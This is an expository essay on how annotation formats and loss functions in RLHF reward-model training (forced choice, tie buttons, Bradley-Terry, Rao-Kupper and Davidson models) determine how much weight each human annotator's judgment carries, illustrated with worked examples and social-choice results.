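# How Annotation Formats Set Each Annotator's Weight in Reward Models

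## How many people's judgments become one reward score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) train reward models on human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimize the language model against the reward model.

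Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, often disagree. One may prefer a short response while another wants details, but the reward model still gives each response one score. How the disagreement is resolved depends mostly on two design choices. The first is the response format, the set of answers an annotator may give. The second is the loss function, the formula for how badly a set of scores fits those answers, which training minimizes.

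### From labeled pairs to a score

An annotator usually reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and reports which is better. Comparisons work as training data in large part because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The simplest format offers only A or B, while a five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not report a tie. Lambert adds that these ratings were still reduced to A or B before training, so a format can let people express more than the loss uses.

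The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers B to A at p_B / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A) = σ(d), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and d is the reward difference, which is positive when B has the higher reward. The model predicts that B wins 50% of the time when d = 0, 73% when d = 1, and 88% when d = 2. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on their difference.

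Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each labeled pair this means minimizing

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient for this formula to be right. Each response has a single true utility, which is the same for all annotators. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases is drawn at random from a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every annotator and every pair. Under these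 assumptions, an annotator who picks the less popular response does so because of an unusual random bias, not a different view of what a good answer is.

They also point out that reward modeling data contain few comparisons per response. A public leaderboard of chatbots had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. A reward model can score these responses only because its neural network applies what it has learned from other texts. One annotator's answer on one pair therefore also shifts the scores of responses that the annotator never saw.

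Pooled training, the default, fits one reward model to all annotators' answers without recording who gave which. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats annotators as interchangeable, so a conflict between two people counts as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable when one of them got a fact wrong, but it seems less reasonable for preference data in general. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) cite an analysis of two public datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

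If the remaining disagreement is real, fitting a reward model amounts to making a collective decision, whether or not anyone intended it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make this general argument in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* for borrowing from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one. They call pooled reward training a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation" and want developers to choose openly who gives feedback, in what format, and by what rule to combine it.

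The same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. In one example, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count, a points system whose ranking Bradley-Terry training reproduces in an idealized setting, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, elects A. Ranked pairs, another voting method, elects B. Developers still have to choose a rule even if one objects that a reward model is not an election and that they mostly want a good product, though they would then choose it on different grounds.

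### Whose unit of preference?

A developer who wants the response with the greatest total benefit to the annotators has to add up their utilities, which economists and philosophers have long known to be difficult. If a person's preferences are consistent enough, their choices between gambles can show numerically how much they value each outcome. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between getting a particular response for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best response and a 30% chance of the worst. On a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, they value that response at 0.7. But the scale is arbitrary. Any other zero point and unit would describe the same choices equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

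Each person's zero point cancels out when B is compared with A, but the units affect the result. Suppose one person scores B 1 point above A and another scores A 2 points above B. The sum favors A. Rewriting the second person's scores in a unit four times as large turns the 2 into 0.5, and the sum then favors B, although neither person has changed their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* says that adding welfare across people makes sense only if any rescaling multiplies everyone's numbers by the same factor, though each person's zero may move freely. Whether such a common unit exists depends on what one takes welfare to be. It is harder to establish for private feelings than for resources, for example, and people's choices alone do not supply it.

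A reward model still has to weigh one person's strength of preference against another's, and the annotation format and the loss together determine how. With a forced choice, people who barely care and people who care a great deal submit the same kind of answer, and the loss treats them alike. With a strength label (an annotator's statement of how much better the chosen response is, such as "slightly better"), a developer may convert the words into numbers, for instance as margins in the loss. Everyone's "much better" then has the same size, and the ratio between "much" and "slightly" sets how one person's "much better" compares with another's "slightly better". A 0-to-100 scale treats everyone's 100 as equal. I know of no neutral option, since every method has to assume some common unit, and developers rarely describe the choice as one about units.

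The Bradley-Terry model measures reward relative to the noise in people's choices. One unit of reward is the gap at which people pick the better response 73% of the time, and the standard fit assumes that this holds for every annotator. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant without this assumption. It sets the probability that annotator u prefers i to j at σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where s is an item's score and γ_u is a scale for that annotator. An annotator with a large γ_u may be unusually careful or may have unusually strong preferences. The choices fit both explanations equally well, and pooled training avoids choosing between them by setting every γ_u to 1.

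Even with a settled common unit, one answer per person would not be enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. If everyone in a population prefers B by 0.2 units, about 55% of the answers will favor B. About 55% will also favor B if three quarters of the people prefer B by 1 unit and one quarter prefer A by 5, but average utility is then half a unit higher for A. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a very strong preference moves the vote share little more than a fairly strong one. Halpern and colleagues generalize this argument to any response curve that is not a straight line.

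Asking the same person again would help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must resolve. The result assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given utility gap, so it assumes a common unit of utility rather than deriving one. Repeats are also scarce in practice. One leaderboard dataset cited in the paper had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

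### Pull and effective weight

We can find the unit a method uses by measuring how hard each answer pushes on the score. An answer's pull is the absolute value of the derivative of that annotator's loss term with respect to d. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, an annotator who chose B contributes −log σ(d), with a pull of 1 − σ(d), and an annotator who chose A contributes −log σ(−d), with a pull of σ(d). Each pull equals the probability the model currently gives to the opposite answer, so it is near 1 for a very unlikely answer and near 0 for a very likely one. When d is free to move, training settles where the total pulls toward A and toward B cancel.

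Effective weight is how much the fitted reward depends on one annotator's answers, compared with another's. For people who judged the same pair, pull gives a good first measure of it. If a developer counts one answer slightly more than once, the fitted d shifts by an amount proportional to that answer's pull, divided by the summed second derivatives of all the loss terms. Everyone on the pair shares that divisor, so the influences of two annotators stand in the same ratio as their pulls. (This holds for small changes. To find the effect of deleting an answer outright, one has to refit without it.)

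An annotator's weight also depends on how many answers they give across the dataset. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs with four answers each, drew on 227 annotators, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). That is an average of about 184 answers each, but the work may not be spread evenly. Someone who labels ten times as many pairs as a colleague has ten times as many chances to influence the model.

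Depending on the annotation format, some answers can also influence the reward model more than others. The loss has no term for who gave an answer, so pooled training satisfies what Conitzer and colleagues call anonymity: the outcome stays the same if two people swap their ballots. But the loss can still give "strongly" more influence than "slightly", and people use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of ratings at the two ends of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. A loss that gives extreme answers more influence would give the second annotator more influence overall, even though nobody decided that this person's taste should count for more.

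Finally, data cleaning may remove an answer, leaving it with no weight. The *ResponseRank* experiments randomly keep one of MultiPref's four answers per pair, which wastes data but treats annotators equally on average. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five answers per pair and averages the three that agree most, so a dissenter's answer counts in full when there are three annotators but can be dropped when there are five.

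Direct measurements of any of this are rare. Major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single merged label, as Xu and colleagues complain, and most come with no analysis by annotator. Two exceptions are MultiPref, which records who answered, and HelpSteer2, which at first gave only average scores but later added the individual ones. Most statements about an annotator's weight are instead derived from the loss. Such a derivation shows exactly what the loss does with a given answer, but not how often real people give that answer or how far a large network's shared parameters dilute the effect.

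### Three annotators and one pair

To compare the formats, suppose Ana and Ben slightly prefer response B, while Chris strongly prefers response A. Each judges the pair once, and training fits d to this pair alone. Since all three give the same number of answers, any difference in their effective weight must come from the pull of those answers or from data cleaning.

Two of the three people prefer B. Whether one "strongly" rating should outweigh two "slightly" ratings depends on how Chris's unit compares with Ana's and Ben's, which the description doesn't specify. The later sections keep these three people's opinions fixed and vary the format and loss, so any change in d comes from the method.

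## Choosing one of two responses

OpenAI and Anthropic trained the reward models for their early assistants on choices between two responses. Their annotators gave more detailed answers, which the developers reduced to these choices.

### What annotators saw in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors labeled the data. For each prompt, a labeler rated the overall quality of four to nine responses on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them from best to worst, with ties welcome. The reward model's loss used only the ranking, which OpenAI split into every possible pair after dropping the ties.

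A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The loss divides by the number of pairs, so a labeler's long ranking has about the same total weight as a short one. Within a ranking, "best beats second best" counts as much as "best beats worst". OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs together because the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled into one dataset.

At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible responses at each turn. They answered on the eight-point scale mentioned earlier, shown as a row of buttons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) kept a comparison only if the worker had pressed a button stronger than the weakest. They then treated the rest "as binary and of equal weight". If Ana and Ben had pressed the weakest button for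 B, Anthropic would have discarded both answers, leaving only Chris's. The rest of this section assumes that every answer counts.

### The pull of one choice

As the previous section showed, the pull of a choice equals the probability the model currently gives the opposite answer, which is σ(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)). The pull is 1/2 when the two rewards are equal, 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. It never exceeds 1. The formula uses only the current rewards, so a choice has the same pull however strongly the annotator feels about it.

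In the running example, Ana and Ben choose B and Chris chooses A. Training settles where the pulls cancel:

2σ(−d) = σ(d), so σ(d) = 2/3 and d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

B gets the higher reward. The answers and the fitted d would have been the same if Chris had only slightly preferred A, or if Ana had strongly preferred B.

At this point Ana and Ben each have a pull of 1/3 and Chris has a pull of 2/3. The total pulls of the two sides must balance, so each member of the smaller side, here only Chris, pulls harder. A dissenter with only a mild preference would pull exactly as hard as Chris. If n_B people choose B and n_A choose A, the fit gives d = ln(n_B / n_A), which measures how lopsided the vote was.

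Bai and colleagues tested this interpretation of the reward on held-out comparisons. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the share of workers who chose the higher-scoring response closely followed the logistic curve. A score gap of 2 therefore means that about 88% of such workers would choose the higher-scoring response, whether or not they care much about the choice.

### More than two responses

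With two responses, the majority's choice gets the higher reward. With three or more, it may not, because each response has a single reward that must fit several votes at once.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what happens when annotators differ and the reward model has no record of the differences. In their setting each person has a fixed utility for every response and always picks the one with the higher utility. Let p(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y. The Borda count of x is

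BC(x) = the average of p(x, y) over all responses y,

where p(x, x) counts as 1/2. This is the Borda voting rule in different units. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, so a candidate's points add up to its head-to-head wins over all voters and rivals.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that Bradley-Terry training gives x a higher reward than y exactly when BC(x) > BC(y). The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also proves that the reward and BC rankings are the same.

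The proof uses the balance of pulls. At the minimum of the loss, the pulls on each response's reward cancel, which means that

Σ σ(r_x − r_y) = Σ p(x, y), with both sums over all y other than x.

The left side is the total of wins that the model predicts for x, and the right side is the actual total. Suppose that x has a higher Borda count than y, but its reward is no higher. The model then predicts that x does no better than y against any third response, and no better than even against y itself. So the predicted total for x is at most the predicted total for y. But the actual total for x is larger, and predicted and actual totals must be equal, so this is impossible. (The theorem also allows a penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the argument.)

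Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, shown here for ten people. The first three rows give utilities.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 person | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda points | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted reward, relative to Y | −0.15 | 0 | −1.17 |

X has more than twice the average utility of Y, and six of the ten people prefer it to either alternative. Y still gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. Solving the equations above gives the last row. The fitted model predicts that X beats Y 46% of the time, but the actual share is 60%. If the developer removed Z from the data, X's reward would exceed Y's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the order of X and Y depends on which other responses annotators saw.

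*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for consensus may partly explain why some chatbots feel like "the safe average", which people usually attribute to safety training. The paper's explanation seems plausible, but it is a prediction from the theorem, not a measurement.

The Borda count also gives everyone the same unit of preference, which is one place in a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for a response with that response's percentile in the person's own ranking, then averages the percentiles. Everyone's scale therefore has the same length, and the distance between two responses depends on how many responses are ranked between them. For the six people who love X, the step from Z up to Y is worth 1 unit of utility and the step from Y up to X is worth 7, but each counts as one place.

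The rewards still rank responses correctly, by average utility, if each person's deviation from the average is random, with the same distribution for every response and independent between responses (given mild conditions on the distribution). This result fails when some responses divide people much more than others do. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equaled the option's number. Above 0.8, utility was twice the number for half the people and zero for the other half, so average utility kept rising smoothly. But the Borda count falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, and the learned rewards followed the Borda count.

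Real preference data fall far short of the theorem's assumptions because most responses appear in only one comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, after relabeling half of them so that the prompt no longer indicated whether the label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness alone and 25% for the one trained on both. So pooled training produces a compromise between conflicting standards in a real network, though this test can't establish that the compromise follows the Borda count.

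### When choices carry intensity

In the theorem, annotators always pick the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, especially when they see little difference between the two responses. If they become more consistent as the difference grows, the strength of their preferences affects how often they choose each response.

Suppose many people judge the running example's pair, a third like Ana, a third like Ben and a third like Chris. Those like Ana and Ben barely care and pick B 60% of the time, while those like Chris pick A 95% of the time. B then gets (60 + 60 + 5) / 3, or about 42%, of the answers. As a result, d settles at about −0.34 and A has the higher reward, even though two thirds of the people prefer B. If only Ana, Ben and Chris answer, once each, their answers don't average out this way and d stays at ln 2.

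This effect is limited because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If people like Ana and Ben picked B more than 75% of the time, B would keep its majority no matter how much Chris's group cared.

The noise also has to vary with the difficulty of the pair, because misclicks that are equally common on easy and hard pairs carry no information about intensity. A good fit to the logistic curve does not show that the noise varies this way. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can describe either annotators who are each consistent but differ from one another, or a fixed difference in quality with randomness in each comparison.

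### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a model trained on noisy choices can serve a population with different tastes. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably users pick the response with the higher utility. Gölz et al. assume from the start that all users' utilities are in a common unit and can be compared.

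A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

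when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. For large β this is about β/2. If RLHF may move the language model as far as it likes, it ends up choosing the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of this expression, and for large β at least about β.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for Borda |
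|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower bound comes from a population in which a small group strongly prefers one special response. For example, let β = 5 and suppose that 20% of users give the special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others. But it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the majority's slight preference against it offsets the minority's strong preference for it. The other responses also tie with each other, so the choices barely reveal which response is special. Gölz and colleagues tune the group sizes to make the tie exact.

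The problem gets worse when users are more decisive, because a larger β makes the logistic curve flatten at smaller utility differences, so strong preferences look much like moderate ones. When β is small, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range and vote shares closely track average utility, but detecting small differences takes many answers.

Part of RLHF's loss comes from how it combines annotators' choices. Nash learning from human feedback uses the same binary data without fitting a reward to each response. It looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any permitted alternative. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion exactly matches the lower bound. This guarantee applies only to the average over all users and, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes, does not extend to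 subgroups.

In practice, RLHF limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues find much worse cases under this limit. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it can be unbounded at a fixed β if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently. In the exponential case, annotators mostly compare two ordinary responses with a third that the starting model almost never produces. The rewards fit these frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between the two ordinary responses, and put those two in the wrong order. The limit on movement then restricts the language model to those two responses.

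A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favorable to RLHF. In it, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyze a version that clips the rewards, and in the subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the language model produces before RLHF. A developer can reduce that mismatch by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses. All these bounds describe worst cases, so they don't estimate the loss for any actual group of annotators.

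### Equal answers, unequal influence

The forced choice is appealing because annotators can't mark a preference as strong, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more. An annotator can still lie about which response is better, and the Borda count sometimes rewards that. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

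But in their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% choose the response that leaves it out, that response leads by ln 4, or about 1.39. When each student always chooses the response they prefer, the lead is the same whether the information is mildly useful to the other 20% or determines whether they can afford college. I think this is a serious objection when a response matters much more to some users than to others. It is weaker for differences in tone or length, which probably matter more equally to users.

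Even when every answer counts equally, people who answer more comparisons also have more influence. If Chris's choice of A entered the data twice, d would fall from 0.69 to 0, and a third copy would lower it to −0.41. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. Pay also affected how much workers contributed. Among the regular workers, those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were paid per task, while those from the freelancing site Upwork could be paid by the hour. The two groups were similar in size, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of a week's comparisons.

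Answering more consistently can also give an annotator more weight. Someone who picks A 95% of the time adds a net 0.9 votes for A per answer, while someone who picks B 60% of the time adds a net 0.2 votes for B. The first person therefore has 4.5 times the weight of the second. This consistency can come from strong feelings, careful reading, or a crude rule such as always choosing the longer response.

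Developers may also decide whose answers count before training begins. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened labelers partly on how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons. Those labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement and later found that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. When OpenAI trained reward models on answers from four fifths of its labelers, the models predicted those labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. Whose answers went into training apparently made little difference within the screened group, but people whose judgments differed more from the researchers' were less likely to be in that group.

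## Allowing annotators to call a tie

A forced choice turns Ana's and Ben's slight preferences into two full votes for B. Suppose the form also has a button for "about equally good". Ana and Ben may well press it, while Chris, who strongly prefers A, still chooses A. Nobody's opinion has changed, but two of the three answers are now ties, and the developer has to decide how the loss should use those ties.

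### What the button changes

Without a tie button, an annotator who sees almost no difference between two responses still has to pick one, and that pick counts as much as anyone else's. Its value depends on how the annotator chooses. Someone who follows a slight preference, as Ana and Ben do, gives the developer information. Random picks cancel out over many annotators but can decide a pair that only one or two people judge. A habit, such as always picking the longer response, adds a bias that more data won't remove.

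With the button, all of these people can answer "tie", which makes them indistinguishable in the data. Whether they answer "tie" depends on how large a difference must be before they report it. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a statistics thesis, assumed that a judge calls a tie whenever the difference between their reactions to two items falls below a threshold. On this view, forbidding ties amounts to assuming that judges notice every difference, however small. The thesis also noted that analysts at the time either ignored ties or divided them between the two items, equally or at random.

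### Dropping or splitting ties

Dropping a tie removes its term from the loss, so the tie has no effect on training. OpenAI did this with the tied ranks in its InstructGPT data. Meta went further with Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) reports that its developers kept only pairs where the annotator had called one response "better" or "significantly better". Llama 2, its predecessor, had a label for "negligibly better / unsure", and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out pairs whose annotators' answers average to zero. Later sections discuss both.

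The other simple treatment counts a tie as half a vote for each response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds and could prefer either one, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. "Equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip, and "can't compare" answers were left out of the data. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used the same treatment for an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. It collected about 21,500 comparisons with the answers "better", "worse" and "equally good", and treated ties as "soft 50% labels".

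For a half-vote tie the loss term is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

and its derivative is σ(d) − ½. The pull is therefore zero when the rewards are equal, 0.38 when one response leads by 2, and never more than 1/2. It always points toward equal rewards. If n_B people choose B, n_A choose A and n_T call a tie, the fit on that pair gives

d = ln((n_B + n_T/2) / (n_A + n_T/2)).

Ties shrink the reward gap between two responses but never change which one leads. With one vote for A and 100 ties, A leads by ln(51/50), or about 0.02. If the developer drops the ties, only the vote for A remains, and the loss sets no limit on A's lead.

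### Models that expect ties

Bradley-Terry divides all of the probability between the two choices and leaves none for a tie. Counting a tie as half a vote for each choice makes it fit the model. Two older extensions of Bradley-Terry instead give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper (1967) start from a threshold, as the 1959 thesis did. Their tie parameter is θ ≥ 1, and ln θ is the threshold in units of reward:

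P(B) = e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A)) = σ(d − ln θ)

P(A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B)) = σ(−d − ln θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

Davidson (1970) starts from a different requirement. Among people who do choose, the odds of B over A should stay at e^d, as in Bradley-Terry, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities. With a tie parameter ν ≥ 0, this gives

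P(B) = e^d / Z, P(A) = 1 / Z, P(tie) = νe^(d/2) / Z, where Z = 1 + e^d + νe^(d/2).

Both reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible, at θ = 1 or ν = 0. When the rewards are equal, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(ν + 2) under Davidson, so θ = 2 and ν = 1 both mean that a third of people call a tie between equal responses. (Chen and colleagues write Davidson's parameter as half of ν, so their value of 1 is 2 here.)

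To find the pull of a tie, differentiate −log P(tie). Under Rao-Kupper, −log P(tie) is −log σ(d − ln θ) − log σ(−d − ln θ) plus a constant, and the derivative is

−(1 − P(B)) + (1 − P(A)) = P(B) − P(A).

Under Davidson, −log P(tie) is log Z − d/2 plus a constant, and the derivative is

P(B) + ½P(tie) − ½ = ½(P(B) − P(A)).

In both models the derivative is zero when the rewards are equal and otherwise has the same sign as d, so training on a tie moves the rewards closer together. The derivative's magnitude is the gap between the two choice probabilities in the Rao-Kupper model and half that gap in the Davidson model. Counting a tie as half a vote for each response gives the same derivative as Davidson's formula with ν = 0.

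### The running example with a tie button

Ana and Ben now call a tie, and Chris chooses A. If each tie counts as half a vote for A and half a vote for B, A has two votes and B has one, so d = ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69.

For Davidson's model, the pulls balance when P(B) + ½P(tie) = 1/3. With x = e^(d/2) and ν = 1, this becomes 2x² + x/2 − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.593 and d ≈ −1.04. Ana and Ben each have a pull of 1/6 and Chris has 1/3. These pulls are the same as with half votes, but the gap is larger because Davidson's model assigns some probability to ties even between unequal responses, so two ties are weaker evidence that A and B are equal.

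| Treatment | Pull of a tie when one response leads by 2 | Fitted d |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (Ana and Ben choose B) | no ties | 0.69 |
| Drop ties | 0 | falls without limit |
| Half votes | 0.38 | −0.69 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.29 | −1.04 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 0.72 | −0.60 |

The forced choice favors B, but adding a tie button makes the result favor A under every treatment of ties, because the button hides the slight preference for B that Ana and Ben share. Someone who wants to maximize total benefit might welcome this reversal, since Chris cares more. But the loss doesn't measure how strongly Chris prefers A, so d would be the same if Chris had only a slight preference for A and never used the tie button.

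The reversal also depends on how reliably Ana and Ben would have followed their lean. In the previous section's larger population, where people like them often picked A, A already led by 0.34 under forced choice. If all of those people call a tie, counting ties as half votes widens the lead to 0.62.

When ties are rare, the choice of model may hardly matter. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes 303 students' preferences among six universities, where about 11% of the answers were "no preference". Cattelan fits the data with half votes and with a threshold model, using a normal curve instead of the logistic one. The estimated worth of the London university was 0.98 under one model and 1.00 under the other, and the ranking didn't change. She warns that the results can differ when "no preference" is common.

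With more ties, each shortcut can distort the size of the gap. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and that anyone who would have called a tie guesses at random when forced to choose. On average, these guesses are the same as half votes. Even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit then gives

fitted d = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))].

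The correction always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small. For θ = 5 and a true gap of 1, the fitted gap is 0.58. Dropping the ties makes it too large, at 1.64, because the annotators who still pick a response disproportionately pick the better one. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes data but gives the right gap with enough answers. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the underlying difference, which is that Davidson's model treats whether someone picks a response separately from which one they pick, while Rao-Kupper's threshold affects both.

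### One threshold for everyone

All of these formulas use one θ or ν for the whole dataset. Under Rao-Kupper, this makes the smallest difference worth reporting the same size for every annotator, which is another assumption about utility scales. Someone who calls many ties may have weak preferences or may just be reluctant to call one response better, and we can't tell which from the tie rate alone.

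Suppose Ana and Chris each judge 100 pairs of responses that the model rewards about equally. Ana has a high threshold for picking a winner and calls 60 ties, while Chris calls 5.

Dropping ties leaves 40 of Ana's answers and 95 of Chris's, so Chris has about 2.4 times Ana's total pull. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response doesn't reduce this gap when the rewards are equal, because a tie then has no pull. Once one response leads, a half-vote tie pulls the rewards back together. At a lead of 2, it pulls about three times as hard as another vote for the leader (0.38 against 0.12). An annotator with a high threshold therefore has little influence on which response wins but considerable influence on how far ahead it gets.

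A Rao-Kupper model with a single θ keeps Chris's advantage over Ana at 2.4. If each person had their own θ, their tie rates would imply about 4 for Ana and 1.1 for Chris. Each choice by Ana would then have a pull of 0.80 and each choice by Chris 0.53, because a choice suggests a larger difference when it comes from someone who usually calls ties. Chris's advantage would fall to about 1.6. Chris rarely calls ties, so a tie from Chris would be stronger evidence of equality than one from Ana. When one response's reward is 2 higher, Chris's tie would have a pull of 0.76 and Ana's 0.62. Giving each person their own ν in Davidson's model would not change the pull of a choice at equal rewards, which is 1/2 for any ν.

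Statisticians have long known how to relax the assumption that everyone has the same threshold for calling a tie. Cattelan describes models in which thresholds vary with a person's characteristics and include a random component. One of the comparison models in *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems, is a version of Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each judge. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that one tie parameter is too few for public chatbot rankings, but it varies the parameter by pair of chatbots, not by voter. Pooled training can't use personal thresholds because it doesn't record who gave each answer.

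### Training on ties

Most experiments with ties use labels that did not come from people. Liu, Ge and Zhu found human tie labels too scarce and expensive, so they asked two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's dataset were equally good. Given the same instruction, the models had very different thresholds for a tie: out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama called 847 ties and Qwen called 3,553.

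The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. Liu, Ge and Zhu trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the standard loss and with a Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5, on data with different shares of ties. Either Llama or Qwen labeled the ties, and the other judged the responses. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties grew, and won well over half the time when the data contained only ties. With Llama's labels, it won more than half the time whenever ties made up more than 20% of the data. With Qwen's labels, it did slightly worse.

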